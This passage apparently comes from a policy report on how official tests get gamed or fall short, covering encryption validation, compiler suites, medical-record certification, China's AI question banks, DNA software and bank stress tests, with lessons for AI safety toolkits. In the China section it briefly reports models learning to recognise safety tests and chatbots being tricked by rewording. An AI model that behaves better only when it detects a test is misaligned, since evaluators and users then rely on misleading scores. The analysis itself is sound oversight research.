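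They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the software could link only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database. About 53% of those had a vulnerability, but that is probably higher than the true share, since many products are in the database only because someone reported a fault in them.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, so the evaluators couldn't have looked them up. The other 41% were already public when the products were certified. In one case, the vendor didn't fix three publicly known vulnerabilities until three years after its product was certified.

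Vendors can pay for more demanding levels of evaluation. Products evaluated at higher levels had about as many vulnerabilities as others (a correlation of −0.02, where zero means no relationship), but those vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe (−0.28). Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but it leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained. The evaluation may also not be the cause, since firms that pay for closer scrutiny may be more careful to begin with.

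The most common weaknesses were similar to those in open-source software, so certification doesn't seem to have eliminated any major type of fault. It might still have reduced the number of faults, but the researchers couldn't tell because they had no similar uncertified products for comparison.

A certificate also covers only the part of a product that the vendor submits. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the vendor argued that the vulnerability was outside the certified part, and gave its reasons in a report the public can't read. An AI developer could similarly test a model without the tools customers use with it.

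### Delayed security fixes

A vendor that changes a validated module loses the validation unless officials approve the change. In 2007, this rule applied to fixes for a flaw that made OpenSSL's random numbers predictable. Programmers wrote two patches, but Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module* (2007) reported that nobody could apply either to the validated version without prior approval. In *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, Marquess (2007) wrote that the project had spent several days discussing what kind of fix officials would approve fastest. Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide* reported that approval could take four to six months. Until a fix was approved, agencies had to choose between validated software with a known flaw and corrected software without a certificate.

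Validation later became even slower. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validation have taken up to two years, while vendors now release new software every few weeks or months. A vendor with monthly releases could be 24 versions ahead by the time its certificate arrived. Staff shortages and incomplete submissions contributed to the delays. In 2026, NIST is introducing software that checks submissions immediately, though people will still review them.

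FedRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud services for U.S. federal agencies, changed its policy in January 2025. It now generally prefers an updated cryptographic module without a certificate to a validated one with known vulnerabilities (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers that choose updates must submit new major versions for validation within six months of release.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) continues this approach. Under the new rules, even Class D providers, who must use validated modules, may use later updates to those modules. A clarification in October 2026 excluded any new algorithm an update adds, since nobody has validated it. This is a sensible compromise, because most updates don't change the tested calculations.

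Nobody seems to have counted how many fixes the validation rules delayed or how many attacks resulted. But the OpenSSL case and FedRAMP's policy are good evidence that the delays were a problem.

AI toolkits don't cause such delays today, because firms can change their products without asking anyone. The toolkits could cause delays if customers or courts accepted only a report on the exact version in use. A firm that fixed a dangerous fault in its chatbot would then have to retest it before relying on a report again. Retesting takes an afternoon if the firm can run the toolkit itself, but could take months if it needs an outside laboratory.

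### COBOL and Ada compilers

In the late 1960s and 1970s, a US Navy team led by Grace Hopper, a pioneer of the business programming language COBOL, wrote programs to test COBOL compilers. Manufacturers' compilers treated the same program differently, so a customer that changed computers might have to rewrite its software. The federal government later required official testing of the COBOL compilers it bought, and NIST took over the tests. Developers of GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, still use them. No published work seems to have measured how much more closely compilers followed the COBOL standard because of the tests.

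The US Defense Department commissioned the language Ada and required validated compilers for it. The validation test suite included programs that had to run correctly and programs with mistakes that the compiler had to reject. In the online discussion *Re: Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, a contributor explained that validation ensured vendors had implemented the language without significant gaps. This probably raised the minimum quality of compilers, because vendors could no longer sell the military one that lacked many of the language's features.

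Passing the tests didn't guarantee a good compiler, though. In a 1996 debate, Robert Dewar, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that a compiler could pass every test and still be too slow or unable to handle large programs. Cordes, who worked at the aircraft maker Lockheed, had written safety-critical software with validated compilers and complained that they produced bad code for some of Ada's simpler features. Garlington, also at Lockheed, had found two validated compilers that accepted programs they should have rejected. These complaints come from a few experienced users, so they don't show how common such faults were.

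One reason for the faults was that the suite mostly tested features separately, while bugs are more likely when a program combines them. Users could have asked for more tests, but, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, these would have displaced some of the time vendors spent checking speed, memory use and the weak points of their own compilers.

Another contributor, Dan, recalled that the suite originally had a more ambitious purpose. Its maintainers would strengthen the tests whenever users found a bug, and certificates expired every year so that vendors had to take the new tests. NIST's encryption certificates, by contrast, had no expiry date until 2016, when NIST introduced a five-year limit. AI toolkits can be updated far more easily than either, but a firm can keep quoting an old result for as long as its customers accept it.

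The tests could also be wrong. Official reports on Ada compilers listed tests that the maintainers had withdrawn. The test developers had apparently tried their tests on an early Ada system from New York University, which then became the first to pass them all. According to Scalpone, someone at a conference asked whether every validated compiler would therefore have the same bugs.

### The Juliet suite

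The Juliet suite is the most similar of these cases to a free AI toolkit. The US National Security Agency wrote it to evaluate static analysers, which look for bugs by reading code without running it. NIST gives it away, and nobody has to use it. The latest C and C++ version has more than 64,000 small test cases, and a separate version covers Java.

Each test case contains a version of the code with a deliberate flaw and a corrected version. For example, the flawed version might copy 100 characters into a space meant for 50, and the corrected version would make the space large enough. A good analyser should flag the first and ignore the second. The tester can therefore count missed flaws and false alarms, which is hard to do with ordinary software because nobody knows where all its flaws are.

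Real vulnerabilities are much harder to find than the artificial bugs on which static analysers had performed well. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested six analysers on 27 real projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. Each analyser missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining analysers reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but also produced more alarms.

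The comparison could make the tools look worse than they are if developers had already used analysers to remove the easy bugs from the real projects. But Juliet's programs are also unrealistically simple. Their flaws usually involve a few short functions, whereas a real flaw can depend on code spread across thousands of lines.

Juliet is probably still useful to developers of analysers. If a tool can't find a simple overflow in a 50-line program, it is unlikely to find one in a web browser, and the suite shows the tool's developer exactly which case it missed. Juliet is much less useful to a customer who wants to know how many real bugs the tool will find. Similarly, a small company that runs a ready-made AI safety test can treat a terrible score as a clear warning, but a good score may be weak evidence of how the product will behave with real customers.

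### When a test has a right answer

Public tests work best when the tester can keep writing new questions and knows the right answer to each. NIST can publish its whole method for testing SHA-256 because developers can't memorise the answers to random messages. Fixed questions give less protection, even when the right answers are known, and vendors of medical-record software built products around the test questions. Tests also have to cover what matters, since Fortinet's products ran the X9.31 random number generator correctly and were still easy to break.

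Some AI tests do have right answers, but they measure what a model can do. A mathematics problem has a correct solution, and a model passes a test of breaking into a practice computer by finding a hidden password. Safety tests often depend on a judgment about how a model ought to behave, and people disagree about that. Even the human reviewers in Singapore's joint tests of agents sometimes disagreed. A firm whose chatbot fails such a test can reasonably argue that the test is wrong, which the maker of a faulty hash function can't do.

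Even a correct answer is weaker evidence of reliability for an AI model than for an encryption product. A hash function applies the same short set of instructions to nearly every message, so thousands of correct hashes are strong evidence that the next will be correct, apart from special cases like Apple's very long messages. A language model might refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply when someone rephrases it.

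Testers can sometimes find bugs without knowing the right answer, by checking how a program's answers relate to each other. *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha, Raunak and colleagues, 2018) used such methods on entries to the competition for a new hash function. It found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference programs, including one in BLAKE, a finalist, that had gone unnoticed for seven years. That bug made it possible to alter a message without changing its hash. A tester can spot this without knowing the correct hash, because two different messages should practically never have the same one.

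The same approach works for some AI risks. A bank could submit the same loan application under a man's name and a woman's name and check whether the model's decision changes, without needing to know whether the applicant deserves the loan. But the check would miss a model that wrongly rejects both applications.

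## Products built to pass an official test

The best-documented allegations that companies designed products just to pass an official test concern American medical software. In 2009, Congress created payments for doctors who adopted electronic health record software, which stores patients' histories, prescriptions and test results. Doctors could get the money only if their software was officially certified. The government later accused several vendors of getting certified with features that worked only in the certification test.

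### How medical software got its certificate

According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) against the vendor NextGen Healthcare, each practitioner could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. A practice of ten could therefore receive up to $637,500, but only if it used certified software, so a vendor without a certificate would have struggled to sell to it.

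To apply, a vendor declared which requirements its product met and named any other software the product relied on. An accredited laboratory then tested the product, and a certifying body decided whether to certify it. Both relied heavily on what the vendor told them. The laboratory followed official step-by-step test scripts, which vendors received in advance. The Department of Justice calls the test a snapshot because it checked certain cases and did not confirm that a product met every requirement in every situation.

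Vendors could use the published scripts to find their mistakes before the official test, as they can with AI toolkits. But some requirements covered far more than a script could check. For example, the software had to use RxNorm, a standard list that gives each drug a code, but a script could test only a few of the codes.

### Three settlements

The simplest case involves eClinicalWorks. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* announced a settlement with the company in 2017. Its software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program. It also alleged that the software did not always reliably check for drug interactions.

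A small change to the test, choosing codes at random, would have exposed a product that knew only 16. If the full list has 10,000 codes and the laboratory picks one at random, such a product would fail 99.84% of the time. Random codes are less likely to reveal smaller gaps. A product that knew 90% of the list would still pass a test of 16 random codes about 19% of the time.

Greenway Health, an electronic health records vendor, settled with the government in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, the government alleged that Greenway altered the software it used for the test run to make the certifying body believe its product could use the required medical vocabulary. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery adds that Greenway allegedly wrote the software to pass publicly available scripts because it wanted to be among the first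 vendors with the new certificate.

The government also accused Greenway of leaving a known error in an earlier product. Doctors had to give patients a written summary after a certain share of visits, and the product miscalculated that share. Some doctors would have lost their payments if Greenway had corrected the error. These customers also benefited from the error, so they had little reason to complain.

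NextGen settled in 2023, and the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* describes an auxiliary product designed only to perform the test scripts. NextGen sold its main program with a set of templates, which its developers could change much faster than the program. According to the complaint, NextGen built the missing features into a temporary version of the templates, used that version in the February 2013 test, and did not mention it on a form that asked about additional software.

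The complaint quotes one NextGen employee who compared the plan to "faking the certification" and a manager who later wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." NextGen spent the next seven or eight months trying to build a product that did what the test had shown. The version it released still had serious faults, such as "grossly" miscalculating patients' body mass index. The test seems to have led NextGen to build some of the required features eventually, but its customers had a certificate for features that did not work properly.

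| Vendor | Settlement | What the vendor allegedly did for the test | Who started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | $155 million, 2017 | Typed in 16 drug codes | A software technician who had worked for New York City |
| Greenway | $57.25 million, 2019 | Altered its test-run software | The Justice Department |
| NextGen | $31 million, 2023 | Used temporary templates made for the scripts | A nurse and a nurse practitioner who used the product |

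No court decided whether any of these allegations were true. *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* (Commins, 2023) reports that NextGen denied breaking the law and said it had settled to avoid the distraction and expense of litigation. In Healthcare Innovation's *Greenway Health Hit with $57M Fine to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, Greenway's chief executive said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that all the company's products were still certified. The settlement amounts are a poor guide to how serious the gaming was, because each settlement also covered allegations of illegal payments to customers.

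The NextGen complaint is the strongest evidence of the three because it quotes what staff wrote at the time, though prosecutors chose the quotations. NextGen did not keep the temporary templates, so nobody can now establish exactly what the templates did in the test. NextGen's managers had argued that they could use the templates because they were submitting only the main program for certification.

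Random questions might not have caught NextGen. If the temporary templates had worked for every possible question, the product would have passed even honestly worded, unpredictable tests, and customers would still have received a different version. The laboratory would have had to test the version on sale. Three later versions of NextGen's program then inherited the certificate without new tests because the company declared that it had changed nothing important. Encryption vendors had the opposite problem, since their certificates could lapse when they fixed a fault.

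The bodies that check products may also have reasons to be lenient. In another complaint, the Department of Justice accused the software company Viztek and its parent, Konica Minolta, of hard-coding and making false statements. It also accused InfoGard, which certified their product, of working with them.

### What changed in medical testing

When they settled, eClinicalWorks and Greenway each signed a five-year agreement to have outsiders review the company's software quality controls. Both companies also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty. NextGen's settlement required no monitoring or product changes.

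The government also began requiring vendors to test certified products in real use. eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2024) reports results for 2023, covering electronic prescribing among other functions, and the company's *Certified EHR Technology* lists results for 2022 and 2024. A test on real prescriptions is much harder to pass with 16 typed-in codes. But vendors report these results themselves, so the requirement relies partly on their honesty.

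Other parts of the programme have changed less. *Electronic prescribing* (2025), from the ONC, the government office that runs the certification programme, still publicly sets out the steps for vendors and laboratories. For some requirements, however, the office stopped testing. According to the ONC's *§170.315(a)(10) Drug-formulary and preferred drug list checks* (2016), in September 2017 vendors began simply declaring that their software could check whether a drug was on a patient's list of preferred drugs.

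The office also gives away two open-source test tools, Cypress and Inferno, which are the closest medical equivalents of an AI toolkit. Cypress supplies invented patient records and checks whether a product calculates quality-of-care measures correctly from them. Inferno checks whether a product shares patients' data properly with other software. Vendors can run both tools before the official test. Laboratories were already using Cypress for the same generation of certificates that Greenway and NextGen obtained, so it was not a response to the settlements. It did not prevent the alleged gaming, which involved functions it did not test.

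Cypress can make it difficult to hard-code answers if it invents new patients for each test, just as NIST's encryption tests can if they use new questions. Neither tool can ensure that a vendor sells the same version it tested.

No published study seems to have measured whether real-world testing, Cypress or Inferno reduced gaming. A lack of recent settlements would be weak evidence that they did. NextGen took its test in 2013, the two nurses filed their case in 2018, and the settlement came in 2023. At that pace, if a vendor gamed a test in 2020, the public might not learn of it until 2030.

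### China's question banks

China comes closest to having an official AI exam with a pass mark. Its national standard for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of sampled model outputs must contain none of them. A service must also refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so a firm can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

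According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, these rules require a firm to test its model on 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The firm must also keep a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the 300 that are tested. News reports sometimes treat the two sets of questions as one. Firms reportedly faced a heavier burden earlier. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, described firms preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 for the model to decline.

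There is some evidence that firms prepare specifically for official tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass, much as tutors prepare students for a college entrance exam. The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the report does not give the number of firms that use these agencies or describe what the agencies do to the models. Agencies provide a useful service if they find dangerous answers and help firms fix them, but if they only train a model on likely questions, it may pass without becoming safer on others.

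The standard blurs this distinction. It suggests, as one way to make a model safer, building a bank of test questions, optimising the model with it, and then testing the model again. The clause includes no instruction to keep fresh questions for the second test. Suppose that, after training, a model gives acceptable answers to every question that resembles one in the bank, but to only 80% of unfamiliar questions. If half of the 1,000 questions in the final test resemble the bank, the model will score exactly 90% and pass.

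Two parts of the system make this harder. Firms have to update their questions at least once a month, according to the report 9to5Mac quotes. Officials also put their own questions to the models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese censors reportedly test AI models to embody 'socialist values'*. If firms can't predict those questions, the official part of the exam is closer to a secret test. But Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the firms that helped draft the standard, so they presumably know what officials want.

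Chinese chatbots behave as the political part of the test intends. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three of them strictly followed the government's official positions when asked the same questions in simplified Chinese. For political censorship, training a chatbot to refuse may be enough to achieve the test's purpose, but that is much less true of safety, because users can reword a dangerous request.

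*Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports mixed results outside the official test. Researchers abroad found Chinese chatbots safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said recent tests had found them easier to trick into giving dangerous information when users wrote in English. Much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran the models on their own computers. These results are consistent with firms having concentrated on Chinese-language services inside China, but they don't show that the official test caused that focus. Firms might have done the same because most of their customers write in Chinese.

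Other official checks have also found problems. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. According to Faisal's (2026) *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, Chinese police reported in December 2026 that they had found such problems at more than 60% of the AI companies they had inspected that year. The police inspected registered models and services, so registration had not guaranteed that firms followed the rules. They did not disclose how many companies they had inspected, and they may have picked ones they already suspected.

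It is hard to tell whether the official exam has narrowed what Chinese firms test for. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had such results by launch. The firms may be testing only enough to pass the official exam, or they may be testing widely and keeping the results private.

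The official tests may soon cover more risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have started building a new benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models had become much better at recognising tests within a few months. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score can be misleading even if the developer never rehearsed for it.

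### DNA software and a weak standard

A test can also fail to protect people when nobody games it. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied how American crime laboratories check software that analyses DNA. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the DNA evidence, H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to it, and H₂ is the hypothesis that someone else did. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to test it and write a report. ASB 018, a standard from 2020, sets out what the tests should include. One federal court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results at trial.

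Jin and colleagues found five reports in a public repository, totalling more than 280 pages and all covering the same program, STRmix. Two came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. The researchers listed every action the standard requires, interpreted ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible, and searched each report for passages that could satisfy each requirement. They then compared the laboratories' work with the aims of the standard and an accompanying factsheet.

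All five reports could count as compliant, but the tests often fell short of the standard's goals. For example, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a sample before running the software. In one New York study, users underestimated this number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which contributed to some wrong results. Yet the Maryland and Palm Beach laboratories tested the software with the true number, which an analyst often won't know.

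The laboratories also chose very different amounts of testing. To check whether the software gave consistent results, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's later study used eight samples with two to five people. The standard requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. Maryland found that the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time and wrongly implicated others up to 1.3% of the time. It concluded that the software had performed as expected, though it had not stated in advance what error rate would be too high.

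None of the laboratories used the errors they found to limit which kinds of DNA sample the software could analyse. Judges in two federal cases excluded results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had validated. A defendant can't easily make that argument if the laboratory has set no range.

None of this is good evidence of gaming. Three of the five reports were finished before the standard existed, and only Maryland claims that its report follows it. Laboratories that had never seen the standard could meet it without changing anything, which suggests that it mostly matched what they already did. NextGen, by contrast, allegedly hid how its product had passed.

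The study has important limits. Jin and colleagues looked for the most permissive reading of the standard, and a real assessor might be stricter. They relied on five voluntarily published reports, which may not be typical of the about 90 American laboratories that use STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they have relevant experience but perhaps also a stake in the argument.

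Gaming and weak standards need different remedies. Asking unpredictable questions and testing the version on sale would make hard-coding much more difficult, but would not have improved the Maryland study, where the laboratory chose its own samples and had no definition of failure. A better standard would have required the laboratory to state an acceptable error rate before testing and to restrict the software's use if its error rate was higher.

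AI toolkits can fix some of these weaknesses because a test harness records every answer, while a laboratory can claim in a sentence to have "considered" a risk. AI Verify's process checks are closer to the DNA standard because they rely on documents. Most toolkits also have no threshold, so a firm can still look at a 16% error rate and decide that it expected one.

### Whether firms would game a voluntary toolkit

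These cases show how firms can game a test, but not how often they do. By 2023, federal prosecutors in Vermont had settled five investigations into misconduct by medical-record companies. Five settlements could mean that five vendors cheated and all were caught, or that 50 cheated and one in ten was caught. Most vendors may also have built exactly what the test scripts required, which would not prompt an investigation.

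The incentives to pass were also much stronger than they are for most users of AI toolkits. Medical-record vendors needed a certificate to sell to doctors who wanted the payments, Chinese firms need to pass before they launch, and crime laboratories must finish their tests before using DNA software. A firm that runs Project Moonshot privately has no outsider to deceive and gains little from a false score. Teams within the firm may be an exception. If managers won't release a chatbot until it reaches 90%, the test is compulsory for the team that built it, even though the government calls the toolkit voluntary.

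If customers started to demand good scores, gaming an AI toolkit would be easier than gaming the medical tests, because a firm could repeat the test privately until it got a good result. The firm would also face less legal risk, because most companies that buy a chatbot wouldn't be spending federal money. When federal money is involved, the False Claims Act lets the American government recover three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share. The technician who started the eClinicalWorks case got about $30 million.

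Outsiders would also find it harder to prove that a firm had gamed an AI test. Anyone who can read a program's source code can find 16 drug codes typed into it, but a model trained on test questions contains no such list. The questions may also have entered its training data by accident. The lack of known scandals involving AI toolkits is therefore only weak evidence that firms don't game them.

A customer can protect itself without much effort by asking its own questions, as Chinese officials reportedly do. Suppose a vendor reports that its chatbot handles 95% of harmful requests safely, but the true figure for unfamiliar requests is 70%. If the customer writes 30 new requests, the chatbot has less than a 1% chance of handling 27 or more safely.

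## Test models that financial regulators made public

In a stress test, a regulator uses a statistical model to estimate how much a lender would lose in a severe recession. If the estimated losses are large, the lender needs more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. American regulators have argued for years about whether lenders should see these models. One regulator published its model in full before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has now decided to do the same.

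### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a stress test. When the test took effect in 2002, Fannie Mae published a paper that put the two companies' risk of insolvency, if they met the standard, at "effectively zero". Both reported more capital than the test required in every quarter until June 2008. That September the government took them over as insolvent and eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

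Each company had to have enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in the housing market, with house prices following the path they took in and around Texas from 1984 to 1993. For each quarter, OFHEO's model estimated the chance that a mortgage would default or be repaid early, based on factors such as the loan's age, its size relative to the home's value, and the probability that the owner owed more than the home was worth.

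OFHEO published all of its scenarios, equations and parameters, so outsiders could rebuild the model. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, did this for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the two companies' business. They ran the published model on commercial records of loans that the companies held or guaranteed. To separate the model's errors from errors in the imagined scenario, they first gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred.

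The model still predicted far too few defaults. The mortgages' two-year default rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and rose to 2.5% in 2008. The model predicted about 0.5% for both years, so actual defaults were four to five times as high.

OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In that data, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

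Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same equations every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. In a third version, they added credit scores, the borrower's paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices. They ran all three versions through OFHEO's own stress scenario and compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees, 0.45% of the loans.

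| Version of the model | When estimated losses passed 0.45% | Estimated losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

At the time of the takeover, the published model projected a loss of about $5 billion on every $1 trillion of mortgages, and the best version projected $37 billion. But even the improved models gave less than a year's warning, partly because the test counted only loans the companies already had, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

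The scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO much for this, because the fall surprised almost everyone. They are more critical of its assumption that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, since new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. With the actual path of house prices, the best version would have shown a shortage of capital about two years before the takeover.

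### Whether publication was to blame

Frame and colleagues showed that the model was out of date and the scenario too mild. The law required OFHEO to invite public comments on the test, publish it, and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO's acting director said in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". Frame and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that OFHEO never updated the model because these requirements made changes cumbersome and turned the test into a compliance exercise.

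That is plausible, but they also give an explanation that would apply equally to a secret model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and its initial 2005 budget came with a condition that its director be replaced. In that position, OFHEO might have avoided any change that raised the companies' capital requirements, even if it could have kept the change secret. OFHEO also issued technical amendments to the rule in 2006, so publication didn't make revision impossible.

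Frame and colleagues didn't look for gaming, and their study contains no evidence of it. They write only that the approach "would have allowed" the companies to take risks that the model captured badly. The companies also had little reason to game the test. Between 2003 and 2007, it required Freddie Mac to hold capital of less than 2% of its assets, but a separate legal minimum required 3% to 4.5%, so lowering the test's requirement would have gained the company nothing. Fannie Mae may have had more reason in 2003, when its corrected accounts show capital almost exactly equal to what the test required.

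Publication also didn't lead anyone to correct the model in time. Outsiders had the equations, but checking the forecasts was difficult because the two companies did not release records of individual loans during those years. Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial dataset instead. AI toolkits can have the same problem, because only the bank that runs a fairness test can see whether the results match what happened to its customers, even when the test's code is public.

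### How the Federal Reserve changed its mind

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) began stress-testing large banks in 2009. Its test now uses 21 component models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of dividends

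All the terms are percentages of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9.6% in the imagined recession and its dividends come to 0.6%, its buffer is 2.4% plus 0.6%, or 3%. If the bank finds a way to make the projected ratio fall only to 9.9%, the buffer drops to 2.7%. A bank with $1 trillion of assets, weighted by risk, would then need $3 billion less capital.

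In *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), the Federal Reserve agreed to publish some important equations, estimated loss rates for groups of loans, and results for portfolios of hypothetical loans. It withheld the full models for two main reasons. First, banks could use them to improve their test results without reducing their risks, and might all buy the assets the models favoured. Second, banks might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which each bank overlooked the risks peculiar to its own business. One public commenter on the plan cited the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test as a warning.

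Banks kept pressing for more disclosure. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would publish the models, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*, the two sides paused the case in May 2025 after the Fed agreed to full disclosure. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

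In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* proposed that the Fed publish its models' equations, variables and coefficients every year, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. The Fed would also invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any important change to a model, and would have to respond to comments on a model change before making it.

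The Fed also planned to test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December. It could then publish the scenarios after that date, when banks could no longer rearrange their assets to suit them, although the data would be three months older. The earlier date does more to stop banks from exploiting the scenarios than the models, because a bank that knows which assets the models treat leniently can hold them all year.

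The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). They are largely the same as the proposal. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

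### The case for publishing the models

For banks, fairness is probably the strongest argument for publishing the models. The test determines how much capital a bank must hold, and a bank can't effectively challenge a requirement based on equations it hasn't seen. Publication also lets banks plan, because they can estimate how buying another business or making more of a certain type of loan would affect their requirement.

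The Fed also expects academics, analysts and banks to find mistakes, and there is already a little evidence for this. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions in the final rules came from public comments. This shows that people outside the Fed influenced the rules, but not that the models became more accurate.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who cast the vote against the rules, doubts that such corrections will be balanced. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicts a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowers them. Suppose a model has ten errors, each worth 0.2 percentage points of capital. Five overstate losses and five understate them, so they cancel out. If banks report only the five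 that overstate losses and the Fed fixes them, each correction is right, but the model now understates losses by one percentage point of capital.

Independent academics could report the other five, but they have less money and less private data than the banks. An AI toolkit could have the same problem, because a firm has good reason to report a test that wrongly fails its chatbot and much less reason to report one that wrongly passes it. Inspect is partly protected because many of its users are government testers and researchers, who don't sell the models they test.

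Supporters of publication also think that critics exaggerate the risk of gaming. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, called such concerns "misplaced or significantly overstated" in 2024. In a statement the same year, the House Financial Services Committee argued that if banks could improve their results without reducing their risks, the real problem would be serious weaknesses in the models rather than their publication.

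This reply is only half convincing. Every model of a future recession has weaknesses, and publication reveals them to everyone at once, including the banks that can profit from them. Publication helps only if the Fed corrects the weaknesses faster than banks exploit them.

However, the Fed's history is a reason to be cautious about predictions of harm. Before its 2009 test, many analysts warned that publishing estimated losses for individual banks would be destabilising. The Fed later concluded that publishing them had increased confidence. But the Fed had published results rather than models, and a bank can't use another bank's result to lower its own requirement.

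### Gaming and rigidity

The best example of gaming in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) comes from the late 2010s, before the Fed published its full models. Barr describes banks buying cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would have been little help in a real recession, because renewing them would have become far too expensive as the economy got worse.

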